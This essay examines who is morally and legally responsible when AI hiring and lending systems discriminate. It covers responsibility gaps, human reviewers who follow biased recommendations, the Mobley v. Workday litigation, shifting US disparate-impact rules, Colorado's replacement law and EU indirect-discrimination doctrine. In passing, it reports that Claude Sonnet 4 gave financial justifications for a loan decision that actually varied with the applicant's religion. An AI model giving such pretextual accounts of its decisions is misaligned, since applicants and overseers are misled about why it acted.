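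Someone is to blame in this way only if they had reason to suspect a risk and could have checked for it with reasonable effort. The risk has been public knowledge since at least the 1988 inquiry into St George's medical school. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan reported that some systems discriminated significantly by gender and race in simulated hiring, especially against Black men. Caliskan says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that the scientists who build these systems "know the risks". A company that launches a hiring or lending model in 2026 can hardly claim that it had no reason to check for discrimination.

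Others have better excuses. The small careers website whose advertisement reached more men than women had little reason to suspect that other companies' bids would cause this, and it could not see those bids, although the platform could. European banks that bought their systems had less legal freedom to test for ethnic bias before the AI Act changed in July 2026, so their ignorance of an ethnic gap is easier to excuse than ignorance of a gap between women and men.

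Some harms also remain after a conscientious check. Amsterdam can't be blamed for failing to check its welfare model for bias, but even the corrected model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city's decision to use real applicants in the trial is open to question, but if the trial was reasonable, nobody was to blame for the harm to the people it wrongly flagged.

Culpable ignorance may also deserve less blame than the harm suggests. Suppose two banks skip the test, and only one of their models turns out to have a gap. The banks were equally careless, and philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky one deserves more blame. If a proper test would have missed the gap, that bank was still careless to skip the test, but skipping it made no difference to the applicants.

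### When no single person did it

An investigator may find that everyone involved acted more or less reasonably. One analyst chose the label, another removed the column for sex, a buyer at the bank checked the model's accuracy, and a lawyer confirmed that it held no data on ethnicity. Each assumed someone else had compared the results for different groups.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and large companies produced this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning. They think artificial intelligence makes it worse by involving more people and making systems harder to predict and explain. They also worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

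One reply is to blame the organisation itself. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) defends this by showing that a group's decisions can differ from its members' opinions. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch the model. The bank's policy is to launch if a majority considers the model accurate and a majority considers the bias testing adequate. Manager 1 accepts both claims, manager 2 accepts only that the model is accurate, and manager 3 accepts only that the testing was adequate. Each claim gets two votes, so the bank launches the model, although managers 2 and 3 think it should not.

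The decision came from the bank's procedure, which the bank can change, so it would be odd to attribute it to manager 1 alone. A bank can also meet the two usual conditions better than any of its employees, because it can combine what they separately know and has the power to withdraw the model. Matthias seems to have moved towards this view. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

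This reply works less well when the people involved belong to different organisations, because a data supplier, a software company and a bank have no shared procedure to criticise. It may also disappoint the woman who was turned down, because the bank can pay compensation and change its rules but can't feel guilty.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think society can tolerate some gaps in responsibility. We accept that bridges occasionally collapse with no one to blame, as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller require that a technology reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person. The postcode rule would fail this test, because the bank could have reduced the risk to reliable applicants in group B by buying rent records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the test assumes we know what counts as reasonable care. Engineers largely agree on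 this for bridges, but there is much less agreement about artificial intelligence.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms of responsibility: blame, the duty to explain your conduct to others, the duty of officials to explain theirs in public, and the duty to prevent future harm. A gap can arise in each of these separately. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, even if it is right and nobody has done anything wrong.

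People in certain roles can owe an explanation or a remedy for something that was not their fault. Goetze compares developers to parents, who are expected to apologise and put things right when their child misbehaves, even though they didn't control or foresee it. On this view, the developer and the bank's staff should explain the model's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and correct them. If they can't explain the decisions, they should replace the model.

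In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create such a gap, and that one would not necessarily be a problem.

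These replies make it much easier to find someone who owes the woman an answer, but they don't show that anyone deserves blame. That may be the correct result if nobody was at fault. But there is some risk that a company will apologize because it costs less than investigating. A duty to explain also achieves little if the bank has kept a model that nobody can explain.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that a person sentenced to life in prison or denied life-saving treatment deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for their life. In Susienka's view, handing the decision to a machine fails to respect that person, even when the machine decides correctly. The argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people with existing duties, such as doctors and judges, so it probably applies less strongly to a loan of 5,000 euros.

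### Could the system itself be responsible?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They call an artificial agent accountable if it is a source of moral good or harm and can interact with its surroundings, act on its own and adapt. Responsibility also involves mental states such as intentions, which accountability does not require. People can repair, disconnect or delete an accountable machine without asking whether it deserves this. A scoring model that stays fixed after training might not qualify as accountable, because it doesn't adapt.

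This vocabulary helps us decide which system to repair, but it doesn't answer the woman's question about blame. Most philosophers in this debate think that being the source of a harm isn't enough to make something morally responsible. Sparrow argues that a responsible agent must be one that we could punish, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that moves us. For a machine to meet this standard, we would have to feel that we owed it compensation if we punished it and then learned that it was innocent. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a different argument, that a machine asked why it did something can at best describe what caused the result, and cannot justify it morally.

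Language models complicate this second argument because they can produce moral justifications on request. But those justifications may have little to do with the decision. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave financial reasons for a loan decision that changed with the applicant's religion. This alone doesn't rule out holding language models morally responsible, since people who choose between male and female job applicants also invent criteria afterwards, and we still hold them responsible.

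A more important difference is how criticism affects later decisions. A manager who accepts that she treated an applicant unfairly may feel guilty and take more care with the next one. A language model may apologise and reverse its decision, but it normally handles the next application as if the conversation had never happened. For the criticism to have a lasting effect, somebody has to change the model's instructions, stored memory or training. A system that remembered criticism and changed its later decisions because of it would come closer to being responsible, although Sparrow would still ask whether it could suffer.

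Language models may change the responsibility of the people around them more than their own. If a model writes in its reasoning that a rule will exclude more women, the employer has a written warning in its files, and an employer that never reads such warnings would be hard to excuse.

### One refusal and four parties

To apply these ideas to the woman's loan, suppose that a credit data company sold repayment records by postcode, a software company trained the model on them, and the bank bought the model and set the cut-off. A loan officer then confirmed the refusal. An investigator could record the following:

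| Party | What they knew | What they could have found out | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Repayment rates in each district | How the districts differ in ethnic make-up, from census figures | The warnings that came with the data, and the other data on offer |
| Developer | The model depends on postcode | The gap in approvals, from a test sample with known ethnicity | The features, the label and what it told the bank |
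| Deployer (the bank) | The model refuses everyone in the south | The gap among its own applicants, and the price of rent records | The data it buys, the cut-off and whether to use the model |
| Human reviewer (the loan officer) | The woman's file and her score | Her rent history, by asking her | This decision, if the bank allows exceptions |

The bank has the weakest excuse. It knew it was refusing a whole district and had the most power to stop. Using cheap rent records would also have increased its profit, so it can't easily argue that checking was too expensive.

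The developer's share of the responsibility depends heavily on what it told the bank. Matthias says a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to the users if the manufacturer has made a limitation clear. The bank therefore took a known risk if the developer wrote that it had not tested the model for ethnic bias, but more of the blame belongs to the developer if it promised that a model without ethnic data could not discriminate. To determine this, the investigator needs the contract and the sales documents as well as the model.

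The data supplier has the best excuse, because its figures were accurate and lenders could have used them in other ways. Its excuse would be weaker if it had marketed the data as a list of districts to avoid.

Goetze notes that when many people contribute, it can be hard to assign any of them more than a small percentage of the responsibility. But blame does not have to add up to 100 per cent. If the developer and the bank could each have prevented the refusal, and neither had a good reason not to, both can be fully to blame for it.

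### The person who confirms the decision

The loan officer is the only person who dealt with the woman's application, so the woman may well blame the officer first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice doing so. They made serious mistakes, but attributing the crash to pilot error leaves out how automation had put them in that position.

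Human review of automated decisions is common in hiring. According to the University of Washington, 80 per cent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers correct biased recommendations. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

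Each participant saw up to four sets of five résumés, all from men. In each set, four of the men were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and membership of student and cultural associations indicated their race or ethnicity. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any set in which a participant chose him. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and had to choose three candidates, so they had to favour one group by two to one.

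The first set came without recommendations. The other three came in random order with simulated recommendations, one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates or reversed them. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates, based on 1,526 sets.

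| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

For well-paid jobs, the moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates about 74 per cent of the time, and participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time. Participants corrected the bias only when it was severe, and then only slightly. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concludes that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" as long as these were not obvious.

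Participants were often unaware that the recommendations influenced them. Among those who said the recommendations were not important to them, the chance of favouring White candidates still shifted by an average of 49.3 percentage points when the severe bias ran against common stereotypes, but by only 4 points when it matched them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may resist a bias more easily if they have learned to expect it.

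The experiment probably exaggerates how far a careful recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow a recommendation without choosing anyone worse, and may have used it as a tie-breaker. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and they were not choosing future colleagues. They also completed the set without recommendations first every time, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change, though not shifts in opposite directions. The results are still strong evidence that a human reviewer won't reliably remove a bias between equally good candidates.

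A warning about bias might help a little. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made choices that were about 13 per cent less stereotyped. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

These results weaken the case for blaming reviewers. A reviewer who can reject a recommendation has some control over the decision. But she may not know how strongly the recommendation has influenced her, and she sees too few cases to notice a pattern. An employer that relies on her as its safeguard could test whether she corrects the system's errors, for example by inserting recommendations it knows are biased. If it doesn't, it remains ignorant of the extent of a known risk, much like a developer that never measured the gap.

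A loan officer is more clearly to blame if she suspects the model is unfair to people from the south and keeps confirming its refusals without saying anything. But reporting the problem may be all she can do. At St George's, William Evans knew about the bias in the admissions program and reported it, but could not change the program. His manager, who told him to keep it confidential, was in a much better position to act.

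## Deciding who is legally liable

The woman the bank refused may care less about blame than about whether she can sue somebody and win. She can't sue the scoring model, which is not a legal person, so she has to choose among the people and companies behind it. Her chances then depend mainly on whether the law requires proof that somebody intended to discriminate or only proof of an unjustified effect. She will probably lose if it requires intent, because nobody at the bank set out to exclude group B, but the lack of intent is no defence if effect is enough.

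Under European law, a discriminatory effect can be enough to establish liability, even without intent. American law requires intent in some areas but not in others, and since 2025 the federal government has been trying to require it in almost all of them.

### Intent and effect in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court decided in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that an employer can break this law without meaning to. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory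 in operation". This history appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers who want to narrow the ruling.

The US Constitution, which binds public bodies, is less demanding. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, DC, police challenged a written test that they failed more often than white applicants did. The Court held that a neutral rule does not violate the Constitution merely because it affects more people of one race. The claimant must trace the rule to a discriminatory purpose.

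In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose narrowly. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and nearly all veterans were men. Legislators must have known that women would lose out, but the Court upheld the rule because they had adopted it "in spite of" this effect, not "because of" it.

Swisher calls these two tests "essentially useless" for algorithms, because a statistical optimisation process has no intent. A court can still apply them to the people who chose the system, but it will seldom find those people liable. A manager who keeps the postcode model because it is profitable, knowing that it excludes most of group B, acts in spite of that effect, not because of it. Profit is an innocent explanation for any efficient rule, and that explanation weakens only if she keeps the postcode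 model after learning that rent records would earn the bank more.

### The order of proof

Congress wrote effects liability into Title VII in 1991. A case that gets as far as a full hearing has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller gap.

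Suppose the same order applied to the bank's loans. The woman would begin with the approval rates, 20 per cent for group B against 80 per cent for group A. The bank would answer that postcodes predict repayment and make its lending profitable. She would then reply that using rent records would narrow the gap and raise the bank's profit. If the bank refused to use them, it would probably lose. Her case would be much weaker once the bank did use them, because every rule with equal approval rates would earn less and the bank could argue that none serves it as well.

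Machine learning complicates the first step. As Swisher points out, a model may combine a hundred features, none of which causes the gap by itself, so a claimant may be unable to name the practice responsible. But Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. Getting evidence is probably the larger obstacle, because a rejected applicant doesn't have everyone else's results and usually gets them only if a judge lets the case proceed to the stage where the company must hand them over.

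### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and all of them have turned him down. One rejected him at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

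Judge Rita Lin's 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* decided which of Mobley's claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they support a plausible claim.

Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin said that awareness of a bad effect does not amount to intent. The order is about what the company intended, although Swisher attributes the dismissal to an algorithm's lack of intent. Lin said Mobley could ask to revive the claim if Workday's own documents showed that the company meant to discriminate.

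Workday also argued that these laws bind employers and not software vendors. But Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By her reasoning, if an employer uses a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over 40, the company that makes the program is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others, so it could be an agent.

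At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable, and Lin thought the agency rule closed this gap. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers.

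The order also mentions an earlier appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age law. At least in that court's territory, a recruiter who merely confirms a system's recommendation may therefore take much of the blame without being personally liable under those laws.

Lin let the effects claims proceed because she found that the number and timing of Mobley's rejections, along with the alleged bias in Workday's training data, made a disparity plausible, which is a modest requirement. His rejections alone do not show how the tools treat one group compared with another, and the pymetrics study found that when one company screens applicants for many employers, they are rejected everywhere more often than chance predicts. To win, Mobley would need figures showing that the tools reject Black, older or disabled applicants more often than others.

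In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Mobley met a lenient standard by identifying one policy that affected all the applicants, the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". In the order, quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026), Lin described the applicants as alike in having to compete "on unequal footing". Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people.

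Workday then argued that the age law lets existing employees, but not job applicants, bring effects claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Three more plaintiffs had joined the case, including Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleged that hiring tools can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss her claim, but did not decide whether the tools use such indicators. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), Workday had objected that the allegations went beyond the changes Lin had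 allowed, and she disagreed. She struck out a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The same ruling let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead, even for people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so the applicants would not first have to show that each employer broke the law.

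Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If true, this is a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it doesn't settle a claim about discriminatory effects. An unbroken work history looks like a qualification, but requiring one would exclude many people who have been seriously ill. Workday also said that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. This is more relevant to an effects claim, and the plaintiffs will presumably want to see the results.

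Other claimants have sued the deployer. Swisher cites a case from August 2025 in which an applicant alleges that the broadcaster Sirius XM used another company's screening tools, which relied on postcodes and colleges that correlate with race. In 2023 a judge let part of a housing discrimination case proceed against the insurer State Farm over the algorithms it uses to process claims.

### Washington turns against effects claims

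On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give effects cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). That December the Justice Department removed effects liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The rules on credit changed next. Since the 1970s, regulators had accepted an effects test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. In a new rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, states that the Act contains no such test. Its main argument is that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits refers to a lender's reasons, not to results.

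According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a neutral criterion is still illegal under the rule if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. This would cover a manager who redlines, but not a bank whose training program selected the postcode by itself, even though the postcode is useful only because it tracks ethnicity. The rule therefore leaves out the unintentional proxy discrimination that Prince and Schwarcz expected machine learning to produce.

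The CFPB's final rule also bars for-profit lenders from offering special credit programmes that select people by race, colour, national origin or sex. Consumer advocates quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) objected that claimants will find it much harder to prove discrimination just as lenders hand more decisions to artificial intelligence.

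The Justice Department's opinion on employment followed on 9 June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC had been enforcing an unconstitutional version of Title VII. It did not reject effects claims altogether, but would allow them only as a way of exposing probable intentional discrimination. It proposed three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as related to the job unless the claimant shows otherwise.
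- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The claimant must identify an alternative that would be equally effective, including in cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Under the first limit, an efficient decision would almost always be lawful, because nearly every feature in a working model improves its predictions and so helps some business purpose. The claimant would then have to point to an alternative, like the rent records, that would not reduce the bank's profit. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, because courts scrutinise age classifications less strictly than racial ones, and Title VII does not cover disability. The opinion therefore does not apply to many of the claims against Workday.

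Other agencies have moved in the same direction. On 30 June the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also abandoned effects cases. Its reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, are that such cases exceed its authority and in practice force companies to consider race.

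### Does effects liability push employers to use race?

The government's constitutional argument starts from the claim that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. An employer who may have to defend each requirement in court, at great expense, has a strong incentive to balance its hiring across groups, which it can do by favouring some applicants because of their race. The Constitution does not let the government discriminate by race, so the government may not pressure employers into doing it either.

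The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. Fearing an effects claim, the city threw out the results, which denied promotion to people who had earned it. The case shows that fear of such claims can lead employers to discard fair tests. But the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city had no strong basis for believing it would lose an effects case. The law therefore already prohibited employers from discarding a fair test just to avoid a lawsuit.

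A group of former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which refers to effects. They also say that the opinion offers no evidence that employers respond by using race, and that it relies heavily on a separate opinion in *Ricci* that only one justice signed.

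Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, adds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only unjustified effects and protects every group. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to driving. Many of these women had already done the work successfully. Dropping such a test helps women without giving them a preference.

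What each side describes can happen, depending on which option the bank chooses. Replacing postcodes with rent records narrows the gap without the bank having to look at applicants' ethnicity. Approving equal shares of both groups, however, requires treating some applicants differently because of their ethnicity. The government's argument is therefore strong against equal approval rates but much weaker against searching for better information.

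The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a bank could adopt rent records to earn more, but might be liable if it adopted them to help group B. A developer who trains several hundred models and picks one partly because its racial gap is smaller would also be at risk, although this is the usual way to find a less discriminatory alternative. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias. An employer who stops testing creates less evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit, but is also less likely to notice a problem it could fix cheaply.

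### What remains in force

An opinion by government lawyers does not amend Title VII, overrule the Supreme Court or bind judges. Rejected job applicants can still bring their own claims over discriminatory effects. Rejected credit applicants can argue in court that the CFPB has misread the credit law, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. A separate housing law covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted claims over discriminatory effects under that law in 2015.

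Some states are moving the other way. New York has amended its human rights law to say expressly that a neutral employment practice can be illegal because of its effects. On the day the CFPB published its credit rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that lending practices can also break state law because of their effects. The conflict may not last, since the 2025 executive order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules. Meanwhile, National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) warns that employers may face claims for leaving a gap alone or for fixing it for the wrong reason.

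Private lawsuits are also an imperfect substitute for a regulator. Experts cited by Claims Journal think there has been little litigation over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know an employer used it. A regulator could investigate a widely used tool without waiting for someone like Mobley to apply for a hundred jobs and then sue.

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could change how people prove intent. Montgomery County in Maryland selects pupils for four sought-after middle schools partly by comparing them with pupils at similarly poor or affluent schools. A group of parents says the county designed this neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the case because these children still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on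 race in middle school admissions* (2026), the question is whether people who say a neutral policy targeted them must also show that it harmed them disproportionately. If the parents win, an American city that adjusts a model to even out results between ethnic groups, as Amsterdam did, could find it harder to get such a lawsuit dismissed early.

### Colorado replaces a duty to prevent discrimination

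In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on artificial intelligence. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including by assessing the risks in advance. Companies complained that it was too complex, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI persuades a court to delay it.

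The new law drops the duties of care and risk assessment and mainly requires deployers to tell people what happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that a deployer must announce that it uses an automated system for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or health care. If the system materially influences a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person refused can have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the result and does not simply defer to the system.

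These rights would help a person whose file contains a mistake more than the woman from group B, whose postcode was correct. A reviewer who looks only at her file can't see the gap between groups, and Wilson and colleagues found that people went along with biased recommendations unless the bias was obvious. How much the rights help her depends largely on how the state interprets the ban on simply deferring.

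Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the replacement law requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. If a court awarded 100,000 dollars and found the developer 30 per cent at fault, the developer would owe 30,000 dollars. A contract term that shifted this share to the deployer would be void. However, a developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or documented.

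### Europe accepts effect

Under EU law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and the Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo without requiring such proof. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it.

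Secrecy can make a discrimination claim harder to defend against. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that staff could not understand, and women earned less on average than men. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a pay system is completely opaque, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. The ruling is about pay, but a bank that can't explain its own model might face a similar argument.

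In Europe, the woman would have a good case against the postcode rule. Profitable lending is a legitimate aim, but refusing a whole district is hardly necessary when rent records would serve the bank better. She would not have to show that postcodes are useful because they track ethnicity, so the bank in the city with the job cuts would have to justify its rule too. EU law covers discrimination in lending based on ethnic origin or sex, but for age, disability, religion and sexual orientation it covers only work, so a pensioner who is refused credit has to rely on national law.

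Two public bodies applied these rules to Facebook's job advertisements in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had bought advertisements for real jobs without aiming them at men or women. Facebook showed the advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated indirectly by sex. France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion about Meta's system in October.

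Neither decision is binding like a court judgment, but both matter for cases like the careers advertisement that reached more men than women. Lambrecht and Tucker tested several explanations before tracing that gap to the higher price of showing advertisements to women. Under European law, a claimant could establish the disadvantage without proving its cause or a motive, and the platform would then have to justify it.

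The Dutch dating app Breeze used an algorithm that offered users the people with whom it predicted a mutual match. Breeze suspected that this made people with darker skin or a migration background less visible, because other users had liked them less often. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct this, and in 2023 the Institute answered that Breeze was obliged to adjust the algorithm. In the United States, adjusting an algorithm to correct a racial gap could create a legal risk, at least for an employer, because the Office of Legal Counsel would probably see the adjustment itself as discrimination.

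### When a proxy is direct discrimination

Some European lawyers want to go further and treat certain uses of proxies as direct discrimination. EU law allows hardly any justification for direct discrimination by ethnicity, so neither higher profits nor the lack of a better rule would be a defence for the bank.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth build on cases about human decisions. In one, a British council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife did not. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination because the pension age itself depended on sex, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. By the same reasoning, a model that relied on a feature just as closely tied to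 a protected characteristic would discriminate directly.

The postcode is not such a feature, since a fifth of the people in the south belong to group A. A second line of cases might still apply. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters at least six metres up in a district where mainly Roma people lived, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected to ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. A lawyer could argue that the first bank's model also uses the district for an ethnic reason, because the district would be useless to it if both groups were evenly spread across the city. Weerts and colleagues propose a test of proxy use that would distinguish this bank from the one in the city with the job cuts.

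The bank would reply that a correlation in its data is not a reason anybody acted on. It could also say that a ban without exceptions is too severe, because many features predict repayment partly by tracking ethnicity and partly for other reasons. The second reply has some force when the feature is a rent record, but little when it is a postcode that predicts repayment only by tracking ethnicity. For now, indirect discrimination is the safer claim for her to bring.

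The EU's AI Act instead regulates companies before anyone is harmed. Besides the developers' duty to look for bias, deployers will have to put trained people in charge of oversight, and lenders will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. A violation can lead to a fine but does not automatically bring compensation for a rejected applicant, who would still rely on discrimination law and could use the company's records as evidence. The EU's new law on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does not make companies liable for discrimination alone.

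### Who can be liable, and for what

| Who | What a claimant or regulator must show | Is ignorance of the gap a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| US public body, under the Constitution | A discriminatory purpose | Yes, and even knowing about the gap does not prove purpose |
| US employer, intent claim | The employer treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic | Usually, and knowledge alone is not enough |
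| US employer, effects claim | A practice causes a gap, and it is unnecessary or a suitable alternative exists | No, although federal agencies now avoid such cases |
| US developer of a hiring tool | The same as for the employer, and that employers delegated part of hiring to it | Not against an effects claim, if higher courts accept Lin's reasoning |
| US lender | Intent, according to the CFPB; an unjustified effect is enough in some states | Yes under the federal rule, no under those state laws |
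| European employer or lender, indirect discrimination | A particular disadvantage, which the company then fails to justify | No |
| European employer or lender, direct discrimination | The characteristic, or something inseparable from it, was a ground for the treatment | No, because intent is not required |
| Online platform in the Netherlands or France | An unjustified gap in who sees job advertisements | No, according to two non-binding decisions |
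| Developer under the EU AI Act, from December 2027 | It failed in its duties, such as checking data for bias | No, because it has a duty to look |
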